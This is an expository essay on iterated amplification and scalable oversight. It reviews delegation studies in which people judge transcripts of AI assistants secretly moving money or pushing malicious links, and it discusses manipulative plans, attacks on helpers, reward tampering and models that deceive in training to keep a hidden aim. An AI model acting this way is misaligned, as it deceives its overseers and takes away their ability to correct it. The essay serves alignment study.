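On deception, people working alone judged 9 of the 17 conversations correctly, but with delegation they judged none correctly. The introduction to Xu and colleagues' paper gives the change in accuracy as zero, but in the detailed results, zero is the accuracy with delegation. Without these 17 conversations, delegation would have done slightly better than working alone, with 36 correct answers to 34.

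Participants had to say whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one conversation, a tutor supposedly helping with gardening tried to get the user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the participant's task into ten subtasks, such as how to remove weeds and keep cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and GPT-5-mini produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and checking payments. It answered all 14 confidently and sent none to a person. In both cases it split up the topic of the conversation, and none of the subtasks was to judge whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Xu and colleagues think this is why delegation failed, and propose instructions that make the model include that judgement as a subtask.

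The error would be less likely in iterated amplification as Christiano and colleagues first described it, because a person who knows the question splits it up. It becomes more likely if H delegates the choice of subquestions, or if H' imitates H's choices badly. The split can then be wrong even if every subanswer is right. Similarly, on the BIG-Bench logic puzzles, GPT-5-mini translated each person's statement into formal logic with full confidence, but sometimes left out the step of working out which statements could be true together.

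The model's confidence was also a poor guide to when people should step in. Xu and colleagues measured how well GPT-5-mini's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.81 on the low-confidence questions as a whole but only about 0.5 on a larger set of deception questions. A confidence threshold of 0.8 can't send the right parts to people if the model is as sure of its wrong answers as its right ones. This is a practical form of the obfuscated arguments problem, except that nobody here was trying to hide anything from the person checking the pieces.

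### When help brings people closer to the model's mistakes

Several of the same researchers ran a much larger study later in the year. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions about deception, unsafe plans, bias, factual accuracy and other matters related to safety. Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the questions into subtasks. It had to state the overall aim and explain how each subtask served it, which addresses the failure on deception. To estimate Gemini's confidence in a subtask, the software had it answer several times and measured how often the answers agreed. Gemini's confident answers appeared as suggestions that raters could edit, and raters answered the rest. Gemini then split the unresolved parts further or combined the answers for the rater to review. Shi and colleagues trained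 several methods for choosing between human and AI answers, but did not train a model to reproduce the results of delegation.

The repair seems to have worked, at least in that accuracy on deception no longer collapsed. On SHADE-Arena, groups of three raters judged 71.7% of the transcripts correctly with delegation, compared with about 61% without help. On Liar's Bench, another deception dataset, their accuracy rose from 46.9% to 48.0% on held-out test questions.

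Over all 3,957 questions, delegation moved group accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5%. This small change hides two larger ones. Where Gemini's own answer was right, the groups became 11.5 points more accurate. Where it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Gemini alone was right about 63.4% of the time, so the results for a typical thousand questions would be roughly these:

| | Gemini right (634 questions) | Gemini wrong (366 questions) | Total correct |
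|---|---|---|---|
| Groups without help | 493 | 132 | 625 |
| Groups with delegation | 565 | 80 | 645 |

Delegation narrowly met the standard that iterated amplification has to meet, with 645 correct answers against 634 for Gemini alone. On the 3,163 test questions it led by 1.6 points, a gap that chance would not easily explain. The comparison is somewhat unfair to delegation, because Gemini could search the web when answering two of the question collections directly but not when helping raters. On FACTS, one of those two collections, the assisted groups scored 12.5 points lower than Gemini alone.

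If developers trained a new model on the assisted groups' judgements in the table, the training data would correct 80 of Gemini's mistakes but introduce mistakes on 69 questions that Gemini had got right. Judgements from people without help would correct 132 mistakes but introduce 141. The assisted data is more accurate overall, but it contains more of Gemini's errors. This matters when training is repeated over many rounds, because an error that people no longer notice in one round is less likely to be corrected in the next.

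On some questions, raters were mostly reviewing a model's work. Gemini had filled in 96% of the subtasks on CulturalBench, a collection about cultural knowledge, and raters had no subtasks left to answer in 86.5% of sessions. In two other collections, SHADE-Arena and one on fairness, the assisted groups' accuracy on the test questions was identical to Gemini's. Identical accuracy doesn't prove that the groups gave the same answers as Gemini, but it fits the pattern of raters moving towards the model.

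One of Shi and colleagues' examples shows how splitting up a question can push people towards an answer. Raters had to say which of two replies a user had preferred. All three raters without help chose the correct reply. With delegation, Gemini supplied subtasks and answers. One subtask, "Which option is better overall?", repeated the original question, and Gemini answered it with the wrong reply, so the raters were reviewing its verdict along with its reasons. All three assisted raters chose that reply. The assisted raters also took longer, between 57 and 347 seconds compared with 27 to 80 for those without help.

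A second example, which failed in a different way, was a question about a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain singer-songwriter and 60 years after a certain producer, neither of them named. Gemini's own final answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, was correct, but the raters didn't see it. They saw subtasks with some facts filled in, each rater's version started from a different person, and all three reached different wrong directors. Gemini had answered one of the first rater's subtasks with Refn's name, but with only 60% confidence, so the software left that answer blank, and the next round of splitting led away from it. Unlike the FACTS Search questions that split well, this one can't be solved by looking up each fact in turn, because nobody can tell whether a producer is the right one until the singer and the director also fit.

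Delegation may not have caused all of these differences. Shi and colleagues ran the assisted and unassisted conditions as separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned participants at random, so they call the comparison observational. Within each collection, different people worked with and without help, and some groups were very small. Eleven people made all the unassisted judgements about unsafe household plans, compared with 43 who used delegation. If those eleven were unusually careful, delegation would look worse than it is.

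The results also depended heavily on small choices in handling the data. At one stage, the software discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers to CulturalBench because of how raters had formatted them, but almost none of the assisted ones. Correcting this removed most of the apparent benefit of delegation on that collection. The overall gain of two points is small enough to treat with some suspicion. The 14-point drop on the questions Gemini got wrong is harder to dismiss, particularly since a different kind of help led to a similar drop. When raters saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasons for each, their accuracy on the questions Claude got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

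Xu and colleagues did not find this drop with delegation. On the questions GPT-5-mini got wrong, individual participants were right about as often alone (19.3%) as with delegation (20.5%). The two studies used different models and questions, and Xu and colleagues chose only questions on which the model was uncertain. People may stay more independent when the model fills in fewer answers, but nobody has tested this by varying only the share of filled-in answers.

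### Splitting up what a person wants

In all these experiments, the model might already have the answer to a subquestion. That is less of a problem when the subquestions are about the user's own preferences. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, studied people who want a website but can't write a professional specification for one. A model splits a short request, such as a wish for a recipe-sharing platform, into a tree of design decisions. At each leaf, the user chooses between options, ranks them, or replies that they don't care or don't know. The model then summarises the user's preferences so far and revises the rest of the tree. At the end, it combines the answers into a full requirements document.

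To measure success, Zhou and colleagues had language models write a requirements document for each of 37 real websites, and treated this as what the user secretly wanted. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, played the user. They gave it the secret document but instructed it to behave like someone without expertise. The score is the share of the secret requirements that appear in the finished document, as judged by another model.

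| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions to the user | Open conversation | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline figure is the tree's 54% improvement over open conversation with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but open conversation did worse there than asking the user nothing. The tree's improvement over the coding tool was 19% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and less than 4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tree still did best with all three models, and scores rose as the simulated user answered more questions. Zhou and colleagues also had a coding model build websites from some of the documents. The websites built from the tree's documents met 66% of the requirements, compared with 34% for those built from the coding tool's.

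These results come mostly from simulated users, which is a serious limitation for a method meant to help people who don't know what they want. A simulator with a complete list of requirements can answer any question about them consistently, but someone planning a first website may have no view until they see the options, or may choose one without understanding it. Zhou and colleagues compared the simulator with real users, but a preference that is already written down is still easier to draw out than one a person hasn't yet formed.

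Unlike Xu and Shi and their colleagues, Zhou and colleagues did train on the signal. They turned users' feedback during the interaction into a reward for reinforcement learning, so that the model would learn to ask better questions and follow the answers more closely. This trains the model to split a task well, a skill that Christiano and colleagues had left to H. Distillation would instead train a new model to write the finished document straight from the short request. That model could learn what most people want from a recipe site, but it would still have to ask about anything this user wants that most others don't.

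## Does a system built from aligned helpers stay aligned?

The case for the safety of iterated amplification is an argument by induction, the method mathematicians use to prove a claim for every whole number. It needs three premises:

1. The first model is aligned.
2. Amplifying an aligned model gives an aligned system.
3. Distilling an aligned system gives an aligned model.

If all of these are true, alignment carries over from the first model to the second, and so on for any number of rounds. Nobody has to work out from scratch whether to trust the hundredth model, which might be far more capable than any person.

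Training might introduce misalignment during distillation. Amplification raises a different problem. Even if every copy perfectly imitated a good and sensible person, the system formed by H and the copies might not be aligned as a whole.

### Aligned at which tasks?

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* that "preserving alignment" isn't a valid concept. A system is usually aligned only for certain tasks and up to a certain level of power. For example, a spam filter serves people well as long as it can't influence which messages they send and receive, but the same program might do harm if it could.

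Suppose model *n* works on a set of tasks *T*ₙ and chooses from a set of possible actions *P*ₙ. Armstrong accepts that developers could probably make the next model as well aligned on *T*ₙ using *P*ₙ. But the next model takes on larger tasks and can choose from more actions, so the induction holds only if it is aligned on *T*ₙ₊₁ using *P*ₙ₊₁. He thinks this is a much more complicated question.

This objection is weaker if aligned means *trying* to do what the overseers want, because someone with good intentions can keep them after a promotion. But that definition makes it harder to know whether a weak system is aligned, since it may have behaved well only because it had no opportunity to do harm.

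*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates the chance of success for a similar chain, in which a trusted system oversees a stronger one, which then oversees the next. In its numerical examples, the chance is below 52% when the final system is 400 Elo points stronger than the original overseer, enough to win about ten games in eleven. It falls further for stronger systems. These figures come from a mathematical model and aren't a forecast for iterated amplification, but they suggest that dividing a large capability gap into small steps doesn't make oversight safe.

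### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

Yudkowsky grants that exact copies of a good person would each mean well. He objects that the induction also requires the system they form to mean well, and that this doesn't follow. He illustrates this with the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about someone in a room who knows no Chinese but answers notes in Chinese by following an enormous book of instructions. Searle concluded that nothing in the room understands Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole could understand it, since a whole can have properties that its parts lack. Properties of the parts can also be missing from the whole, so if the room orders a meal in Chinese, the occupant's taste in food doesn't affect the order.

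He came up with the name "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" when Christiano described what the full tree of helpers might look like. Each helper would be a person who lived for a single day and passed around the phone numbers of other helpers, with no idea of the overall picture. Christiano seemed to find the name amusing but perhaps appropriate.

Suppose these people, by following simple rules, end up running a program that uses Hessian-free optimisation, which none of them has time to learn in Yudkowsky's earlier example. He lets them break the rules whenever their conscience tells them to, but this doesn't help because they can't tell whether the system is using the technique for good or evil.

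Something similar could happen in the transit example. One helper adds up construction costs, another compares journey times, and another ranks the totals. If the winning design cuts a poor district off from its hospital, this may not appear in any of the questions the helpers see, and their good intentions can't protect against a harm they don't recognise.

The thought experiment is a counterexample to the general rule that aligned parts make an aligned whole, but it doesn't show that every system of this kind goes wrong. Yudkowsky asked which narrower assumption Christiano wanted to rely on instead.

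### Where a bad aim could come from

Christiano replied that misalignment results from specific optimisation pressures, meaning selection processes that make whatever scores well more common. He wants to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimising, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat. The narrower assumption is therefore that a system of aligned parts stays aligned if the way they work together doesn't select for a different aim.

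Christiano agreed that aligned helpers can carry out unaligned optimisation, which would put the scheme "back to square one". When a reader accused him of claiming to have removed the pressure towards this, he answered that removing it was the goal. He named several pressures that worried him. People may deliberately search for powerful solutions to keep up with competitors, and be unable to align the search. Ideas may spread from helper to helper because they are catchy, whether or not they are good. A person may also start pursuing a harmful goal, at random or in unusual situations.

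Such pressures can arise through steps that all look innocent. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives the example of an operator who wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of helpers proposes increasing the number of views. Another group, which doesn't know what this subgoal is for, pursues it competently by counting every view three times.

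In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano gives a two-step example. H asks "What does the user want?" and gets back a description of the user's values. H then asks what behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions are sensible, but the system is now maximising a written description of somebody's values, which is the kind of proxy the scheme was meant to avoid. He concludes that besides being sensible, H has to know which kinds of optimisation are dangerous and avoid them. He thinks an unusually paranoid person might conceivably manage this today, but he mainly hopes for progress in the theory.

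H can also create a selection pressure by choosing between answers. Armstrong imagines that H asks several copies for a plan, each with a different starting point, and stops as soon as one appeals. Suppose 1% of the plans are manipulative and H is twice as likely to pick a manipulative plan as an honest one. If each new model learns to produce plans in the proportions that H picked, the odds of a plan being manipulative double every round. They start at 1 to 99 and reach 128 to 99 after seven rounds, so most plans are then manipulative, even though no copy set out to manipulate anyone. Checking plans for signs of corruption doesn't necessarily solve this, because it also favours corrupt plans that look clean.

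Even honest helpers can have this effect. H depends on them to summarise information and predict the results of each policy, and Armstrong points out that a summary containing only true statements can lead someone to almost any decision. A shared bias and skill at persuasion would be enough, even if the copies didn't conspire.

Christiano's answer to the problem of inventing calculus relies on a very large search, so it can't avoid harmful optimisation in the easiest way, which is not to search at all. Some of the ideas the search finds may fool the people who test them. He points out that the group of helpers evaluating an idea can be much larger than the search that produced it, but this protects H only if the helpers can split up the evaluation. The arguments that amplification is safe and that it is useful therefore both depend on decomposition.

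### Corrigibility

Small misunderstandings could still build up without any selection. Suppose H asks a helper to make sure things are going as planned, and the helper passes the request to another, and so on through a hundred layers. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* accepts that the last helper would by default have an extremely distorted idea of what H cares about. Christiano responds by changing the property that the induction has to preserve.

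That property is corrigibility, or willingness to be corrected. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano uses the word for a system that helps people find out whether they built the right AI and fix any mistakes, keeps them informed about what it is doing, leaves them in effective control, and makes sure all of this continues. The word often has a much narrower meaning, such as not resisting an off-switch.

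He expects corrigibility to be easier to learn than human values. An AI system doesn't need a detailed understanding of people to predict that they would object to being lied to, or that someone who presses the off button wants the machine to turn off. If the system aims to do what its overseer wants at the moment, it also doesn't need a special mechanism for shutting down, because it will turn off when the overseer wants it to.

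Christiano is optimistic mainly because he expects corrigible systems to correct small mistakes. A system with slightly wrong values has a reason to protect them, and will prefer to build successors that share them. A corrigible system that is slightly wrong about its overseer's preferences knows that the overseer would want the error fixed, so it will try to build successors that understand those preferences better. Christiano compares exact values to a balance beam, where any slip leads to a fall, and corrigibility to the bottom of a ravine, where a small step to the side leads back to the middle.

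A simple model shows how much difference this could make. Let *e*ₙ be the size of the system's error about what people want after *n* rounds, and suppose each round adds one unit of new error. If nobody corrects it, the error reaches 100 after 100 rounds. If each generation instead removes half of the error it inherits, then

*e*ₙ₊₁ = ½*e*ₙ + 1

and the error never gets above 2, however many rounds there are. But this depends on the correction working every time. If errors larger than 5 stop the system from accepting correction, one bad round can push it past that point, after which the error grows without limit.

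Christiano's argument has the same weak point. He writes that corrigibility protects against gradual drift during amplification unless the drift is large enough to disrupt corrigibility. He grants that some small changes would push a system off course, and that developers would have to design systems in which such errors are unlikely. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* reports that Christiano would be much more pessimistic about his whole agenda if corrigibility turned out to be fragile or impossible to learn safely.

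Critics doubt that the ravine exists. Wei Dai, commenting on Armstrong's post, agreed that ruining corrigibility seems to take a bigger mistake than ruining values, but warned that this "may well be a mirage". Teaching an AI human values may not have looked so hard at first either. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano reported Yudkowsky's worry that a principle that seems harmless in a weak AI may lead to extreme behaviour when a much more intelligent one reconsiders it. Christiano replied that corrigibility would be part of how the AI reasons, learned from people who supervise its individual steps, rather than a principle for it to consider. He admitted, however, that corrigibility learned this way can't protect against failures of the learning process.

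The person in the role of H also has to want to keep the user in control. A religious fanatic may try to promote their religion instead, and a model that copied them accurately would do the same. Armstrong describes a more sympathetic case, in which somebody working with an early model doesn't trust the people who will oversee later ones. That person might use the helpers to find words that would steer the later overseers' decisions, and might think this was the right thing to do. The next model would then learn to manipulate people.

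Corrigibility doesn't have to come from amplification. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) treats the amplification algorithms as one foundation of Christiano's programme, and the idea of an AI that does only what its supervisors would approve of as another. Someone who doubts the algorithms might still want to build such an AI some other way. Keeping the induction without corrigibility is harder, because then nothing corrects the drift.

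### Occasional failures

Even a corrigible helper may fail now and then. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he would feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. This would hardly matter for a single assistant, but a system that relies on many answers has many chances to fail. CeSIA's *Iterated Amplification*, a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, gives the example of a model that misbehaves 1% of the time. If a result depends on ten of its decisions, and one bad decision is enough to spoil it, the chance of failure is

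1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

The problem is worse in a tree. Suppose each answer needs two subanswers and each level adds a 0.1% chance of failure. An answer with no subanswers fails 0.1% of the time, and one with a single level below it fails up to 2 × 0.1% + 0.1% = 0.3% of the time. This upper limit then rises to 0.7%, 1.5%, 3.1% and, at the sixth level, 6.3%. The earlier calculation about permutations worked the same way, but the failures there were honest mistakes. Here somebody could have designed the failed answer to do damage, which makes it less likely to cancel out or look wrong.

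*Reliability amplification* means combining several helpers that usually behave well into a group that does so more dependably. The simplest method is to ask three copies the same question and take the majority answer. If each fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least two of them fail is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

Voting at every step of the tree makes a large difference, as long as the failures are independent:

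| Levels | Answers in the tree | Chance of any failure, one copy per answer | Chance of any failure, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.0003% |
| 3 | 7 | 0.7% | 0.002% |
| 6 | 63 | 6.1% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 64% | 0.3% |

The 6.1% is slightly below the 6.3% above because two failures in the same tree spoil the result only once.

The copies have to be fairly reliable to begin with. If they fail 1% of the time, an answer that needs two subanswers fails about 2% of the time, and a vote among three such answers reduces this to 0.12%. Each round then makes the system more reliable. If the copies fail 15% of the time, the same two steps raise the failure rate to 19%, and it keeps rising with each round. With these steps, the failure rate falls only if it starts below roughly 10%.

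Voting is also harder when a question has many good answers. In CeSIA's example, a medical diagnosis, two of three copies may well name the same disease. But three copies that each design a transit system will probably produce three different acceptable designs. They would have to discuss and vote on the designs, which takes time and gives a bad copy a chance to persuade the other two.

### Why copies fail together

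The hope that larger groups make fewer mistakes goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Karge and Rudolph (2022) state it for an odd number of voters choosing between two options. If the voters are independent and each has the same chance of being right, above one half, then the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

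Copies of one model are unlikely to fail independently. They had the same training, so a question that confuses one will often confuse them all. Suppose each copy fails 1% of the time, as before, but a tenth of those failures happen on questions that every copy gets wrong. A majority of three then fails about 0.12% of the time instead of 0.03%. A thousand copies would still fail on 0.1% of questions, because voting can't remove the shared failures. In a tree with six levels, a shared failure rate of 0.1% at each step could bring back the 6% that voting was supposed to eliminate.

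On some questions, voting makes a bad answer more likely. If each copy has a 60% chance of giving a bad answer to a particular question, a majority of three gives a bad answer 65% of the time. People can also be wrong together, as three raters in Shi and colleagues' study were after seeing Gemini's verdict.

Someone trying to corrupt the system would look for these cases. Christiano gives the example of a clever argument that convinces a copy of him to sabotage the group's work. If ten copies saw the argument, it would convince all ten. Reliability amplification wouldn't solve this problem, because it deals with random lapses rather than failures that every copy shares.

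### Protecting helpers from what they read

Christiano defines an *attack* as any sequence of messages that makes a helper stop cooperating. *Security amplification* means combining helpers into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. His idea is to show each helper so little text that no attack can fit. If the simplest attack on a person is a long and subtle argument, then a person who reads only short, ordinary questions is safe. The group can take in a long argument by dividing it up so that nobody reads all of it. Because the group is harder to attack than one person, it can serve as the helper in a larger group that is even harder to attack.

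This needs a measure of how complicated a question is. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines asking a well-meaning person to make up questions at random. If *µ*(*Q*) is the probability that they produce the question *Q*, its complexity is

*k*(*Q*) = −log₂ *µ*(*Q*)

A question with one chance in 1,024 of coming up has a complexity of 10 bits. He assumes that half the time the person thinks of a larger question and then picks one of its *N* subquestions. If the larger questions *Q*₁, *Q*₂ and so on all contain the subquestion *Q*′, then

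*µ*(*Q*′) ≥ (*µ*(*Q*₁) + *µ*(*Q*₂) + …) / 2*N*

For example, "When did this event happen?" could be part of finding out whether the event helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. If each question has 16 subquestions, 2*N* is 32, so a subquestion that could equally well have come from 33 different questions is simpler than any of them. By this argument, splitting a question makes it safer when the person who sees a subquestion can't guess the original question. Christiano was sure this wasn't the right definition of complexity, but thought a better one might support the same argument.

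He also suggested testing how simple an attack on a person can be. A person who writes a question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce 2 million. He guessed that choosing suspicious questions would reveal attacks between 10 and 1,000 times as often as choosing at random, so it would be feasible to check the equivalent of 100 million random questions. He would feel fairly safe assuming that many questions contained no attack on a careful, well-briefed person. He would feel unsafe with 10³⁰, and didn't know where in between attacks would begin to appear.

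A clean result wouldn't quite prove that the simple questions are safe. If one dangerous question has a one in 100 million chance of coming up, a random search of 100 million questions will miss it 37% of the time. Searching 500 million would cut this to less than 1%.

### What a restricted view costs

Short questions may fail to capture a translator's skill, as well as a radiologist's eye for tumours. In an example Christiano takes from Wei Dai, a translator can translate a French sentence when she sees it but can't explain how. If no helper is allowed to see a whole sentence, the translations get worse. After enough rounds of amplification, the system may have no skill in French and only be able to suggest looking up the words in a dictionary.

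Christiano was prepared to lose this skill too. His proposal replaces the original person with what he calls an impoverished overseer, who can respond only to the billion most common questions, ten times the number he felt fairly safe about. In principle, developers could write all of this overseer's responses in a table and never consult a person again. Everything the system can do would then have to come from combining entries in the table.

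Nobody knows whether copies of such an overseer could together become arbitrarily capable or would get stuck. Christiano hoped they could at least work out how to use outside knowledge, including that of human experts. A trained system could then learn French from translators without giving them a role in overseeing it. The translators might still be wrong or open to manipulation, but that risk might stay separate from the overseer's training. He also thought the table might contain a small core of reasoning that researchers could understand. If amplification works well, he thought there was about a 50% chance that it will use such a core, and that it was equally likely to use a messy one learned from people.

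A restricted view also weakens the reason for having a person in the system, because people can often tell that something is wrong only when they know the situation. Armstrong gives the example of an AI that could run over a pigeon while driving someone to an important meeting. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the bird is a common city pigeon or the last male passenger pigeon. The helper needs either the full context or instructions that cover every such trade-off. Armstrong thinks that giving every helper the full context would defeat the purpose of splitting up the work, and that writing complete instructions for anything complicated would be as hard as specifying human values.

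Security amplification rules out giving helpers the full context for another reason, which is that any additional information about the situation could also carry an attack. Showing helpers less makes them harder to manipulate, but it also makes them more like the clerks in Yudkowsky's bureaucracy. One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's assessment thought that people working with very little information would become "human transistors", the parts of a machine that does the real thinking. The group would then have to make that machine safe, which is the problem it started with.

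Christiano accepted that helpers might not understand every idea the system uses. But he argued that a harmful process inside it would have to involve reasoning about how to subvert the system, and that the helpers could look for that reasoning. He expected this to be easier than coming up with the ideas, provided the helpers can divide up the search.

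## Can the learner copy the amplified system without acquiring other aims?

Even if the amplified system is aligned, X, the fast model that learns from it, may not be. Training adjusts X until its answers look right, but many different models could give the same answers in training and behave differently later. In a comment on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, one reader thought making distillation safe was the hardest part of Christiano's approach. The difficulty depends partly on what X has to learn from the amplified system.

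### Copying answers or earning approval

In the imitation variant, X learns to predict what the amplified system would say. If H and the copies of X work on a question *Q* and arrive at the answer *A*, training reduces the loss

−log *p*(*A* | *Q*)

where *p*(*A* | *Q*) is the probability that X gives that answer on its own. In the reward variant, X writes its own answer, the amplified system scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. H and the copies then only have to judge a transit plan, while X has to come up with it.

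Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would need the reward variant, but their 2018 paper doesn't explain why. One reason, from Christiano's essay *Against mimicry* on the website Arbital, is that imitation can go wrong when the learner can't do exactly what the person does.

In his example, someone teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. If the robot fails in a fraction *f* of its attempts, the chance that it does the same thing as the person on a given attempt is 0.05 × *f*. This is highest when *f* = 1, so the best imitator by this measure fails every time. A robot that learned from people's approval would stack the blocks slowly, because people would prefer that to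 failure.

X is in the robot's position, because one fast model usually can't reproduce everything that H and many copies of X can do together. Christiano thought that falling back on reward was sensible, and that it was the only response anyone really understood, but he still wanted to find a way to fix imitation.

Hubinger adds that judging a piece of work is generally easier than producing it. X may therefore learn more per example from approval than from a comparison with one finished answer, and it may come up with ideas that no person would have had. But X also learns to do whatever else makes H approve, including making arguments that sound convincing but are worthless. People will notice bad ideas that fail quickly, but if the ideas take years to fail, as a transit plan might, the reward variant may look better than it is.

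The reward variant also loses the connection to HCH, which is made up entirely of people. Hubinger shows that even perfect training on approval leads to a tree in which people alternate with models, and each model does whatever earns the most approval from a person who consults an earlier model. An argument based on how people behave doesn't cover those models. He mentions a fix in which H works out her own answer before seeing X's, then scores X on how close it came. This restores the connection to HCH, but presumably loses the ideas that H would never have had.

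Developers can remove one bad incentive from the reward variant by having X earn approval for each step separately. As David Lindner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, explained in a 2025 interview with Filan, ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it, so a model can learn to tamper with its reward in one step to benefit in later ones. Training doesn't encourage this tampering if it passes no credit back to earlier steps and the overseer doesn't understand what the tampering is for. X can still use bad means within a single step, such as misleading H about a plan.

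Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that today's language models owe most of their competence to imitation, and that this is why people can easily get them to behave helpfully and honestly. That would be a reason to be reluctant to move away from imitation.

### X-and-only-X

Yudkowsky doubted that the scheme would work, but he was excited by the idea that exact imitation could avoid the usual dangers of reinforcement learning. He calls one of these dangers the X-and-only-X problem, where X is a result that developers want.

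Suppose developers ask an AI system for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can run the program, check that it solves the cube, and count its moves, so they can easily train the system to write better ones. But the program might also change the contents of the computer's memory in a pattern that transmits mobile phone signals. Watching it solve cubes wouldn't reveal this. The developers want a program that solves cubes and does nothing else, but they only know how to write a score for solving cubes. Yudkowsky expects a careless team to use that score and get ahead. He finds it very plausible that such difficulties would add two years to a careful team's work.

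Exact imitation would avoid the problem. If a person would never hide a transmitter in a cube solver, neither would an exact copy. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with giving someone like Christiano control over the world, expecting him to hand it back, and an exact copy would deserve the same trust. He worried that this guarantee would quickly disappear if the copy were only approximate.

| How the copy differs from the person | Yudkowsky's view of the guarantee |
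|---|---|
| Small numerical differences in its output | Disappears quickly if a clever adversary chooses the differences |
| Exactly like the person, but five IQ points lower | Mostly survives |
| A human judge can't tell them apart | Disappears for any harm that people can't detect |

He also argued that imitating a person exactly is harder than outperforming them. A Go program that a scholar couldn't distinguish from Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese master, would be harder to build than one that beats him. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI system that could imitate people exactly would therefore have to be more capable than they are, and developers would already need to trust it to do the imitating. If they knew how to align such a system, they could use that method directly.

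Yudkowsky and Christiano had discussed a way to get faithful imitation from systems that nobody trusts. Developers would train a million different predictors, in the hope that at least one was honest, and test them against a real person wherever their predictions differed. To see how much testing this might take, suppose a dishonest predictor reserves one millionth of its probability for harmful messages. It has to take that probability away from messages the person might really send. Each test then lowers its odds against an honest predictor very slightly, and after *N* tests they have fallen by a factor of

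(1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ ≈ e^(−*N*/1,000,000)

Seven million tests reduce the odds to about one in 1,100. With a million predictors, some would survive that many tests by luck, so Yudkowsky estimated that developers would need 14 million tests. Each test takes one person a day, so 14 million would take about 38,000 years of work. Christiano thought a cleverer method would need far fewer tests, but he had become pessimistic about using large collections of predictors for other reasons. He agreed that running a million times slower was unacceptable, and thought even ten times slower would almost certainly be too slow.

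Christiano also agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible, but said his approach didn't depend on it. He wanted imitations that could make all sorts of mistakes but would never work towards a harmful end, so they could be much less capable than the original without being misaligned. By the time of GPT-3, he felt that progress in language models had made Yudkowsky's view look too pessimistic. He thought it likely that models would imitate people well enough to do useful work, and share their common sense about how to behave, well before they became dangerous. One critic replied that good behaviour in a weak model is little evidence of how a much stronger successor will behave.

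Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even an advanced system that learns to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. They reply to six arguments against this view, including ones by Yudkowsky, Christiano and Hubinger. Most of these arguments describe how a subroutine inside the imitator could take over its behaviour, which Cohen and Hutter find implausible in each case. Their conclusion applies only to imitators of people. After the first round, the learner imitates a person working with earlier models, so those models would also have to be safe.

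### Where another aim could come from

In Christiano's slightly different description of Yudkowsky's problem, reinforcement learning selects a model only for the result that developers want, but the resulting model may be pursuing something else. This is inner misalignment, in which a learner performs well in training while pursuing another aim. Hubinger distinguishes it from outer misalignment, in which people wouldn't like a model that really pursued the training objective.

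If the better transit design is also the cheaper one in every training example, X could learn to prefer low costs and still get every question right. More worryingly, X might understand that it is in training and give the answers that H wants so that training leaves its own aim unchanged. It could then act on that aim once people rely on it. A deceptive model of this kind would do as well as an honest one in either variant, because X is judged only by its answers.

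Yudkowsky expects inner misalignment by analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who spread their genes, but people ended up with hundreds of different goals, and spreading their genes as widely as possible isn't one of them. Christiano wasn't convinced, because nothing in evolution was designed to prevent this. Developers can train a model on cases where the intended aim and a likely substitute lead to different actions, or where nobody seems to be watching. They can also use an overseer that is nearly as capable as the model, or more capable if amplification works. He thought training an AI system to accept correction would be more like breeding animals for docility than like breeding them to care about one precise goal.

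Christiano's plan for dealing with hidden aims has two parts. The overseer has to recognise when an action serves a hidden purpose, and developers have to find the situations in which X would behave badly before those situations arise. Both tasks need an overseer more capable than X, which amplification is supposed to provide. He considered both hard, and said that if either proved impossible he would largely give up hope for his approach.

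### An overseer that knows what the learner knows

Christiano calls the first task *informed oversight*. The overseer needs to know everything X knows about whether an action is good, and being more intelligent than X doesn't guarantee this. *Informed oversight*, another article on Arbital, gives two examples.

In one example, X has to fill in part of a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions, and should get a high score if its part belongs to any of them. X finds a full solution and shows some of it. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions it finds don't match X's part, so it can't tell whether that part is correct. X can fix this by showing the rest of its solution.

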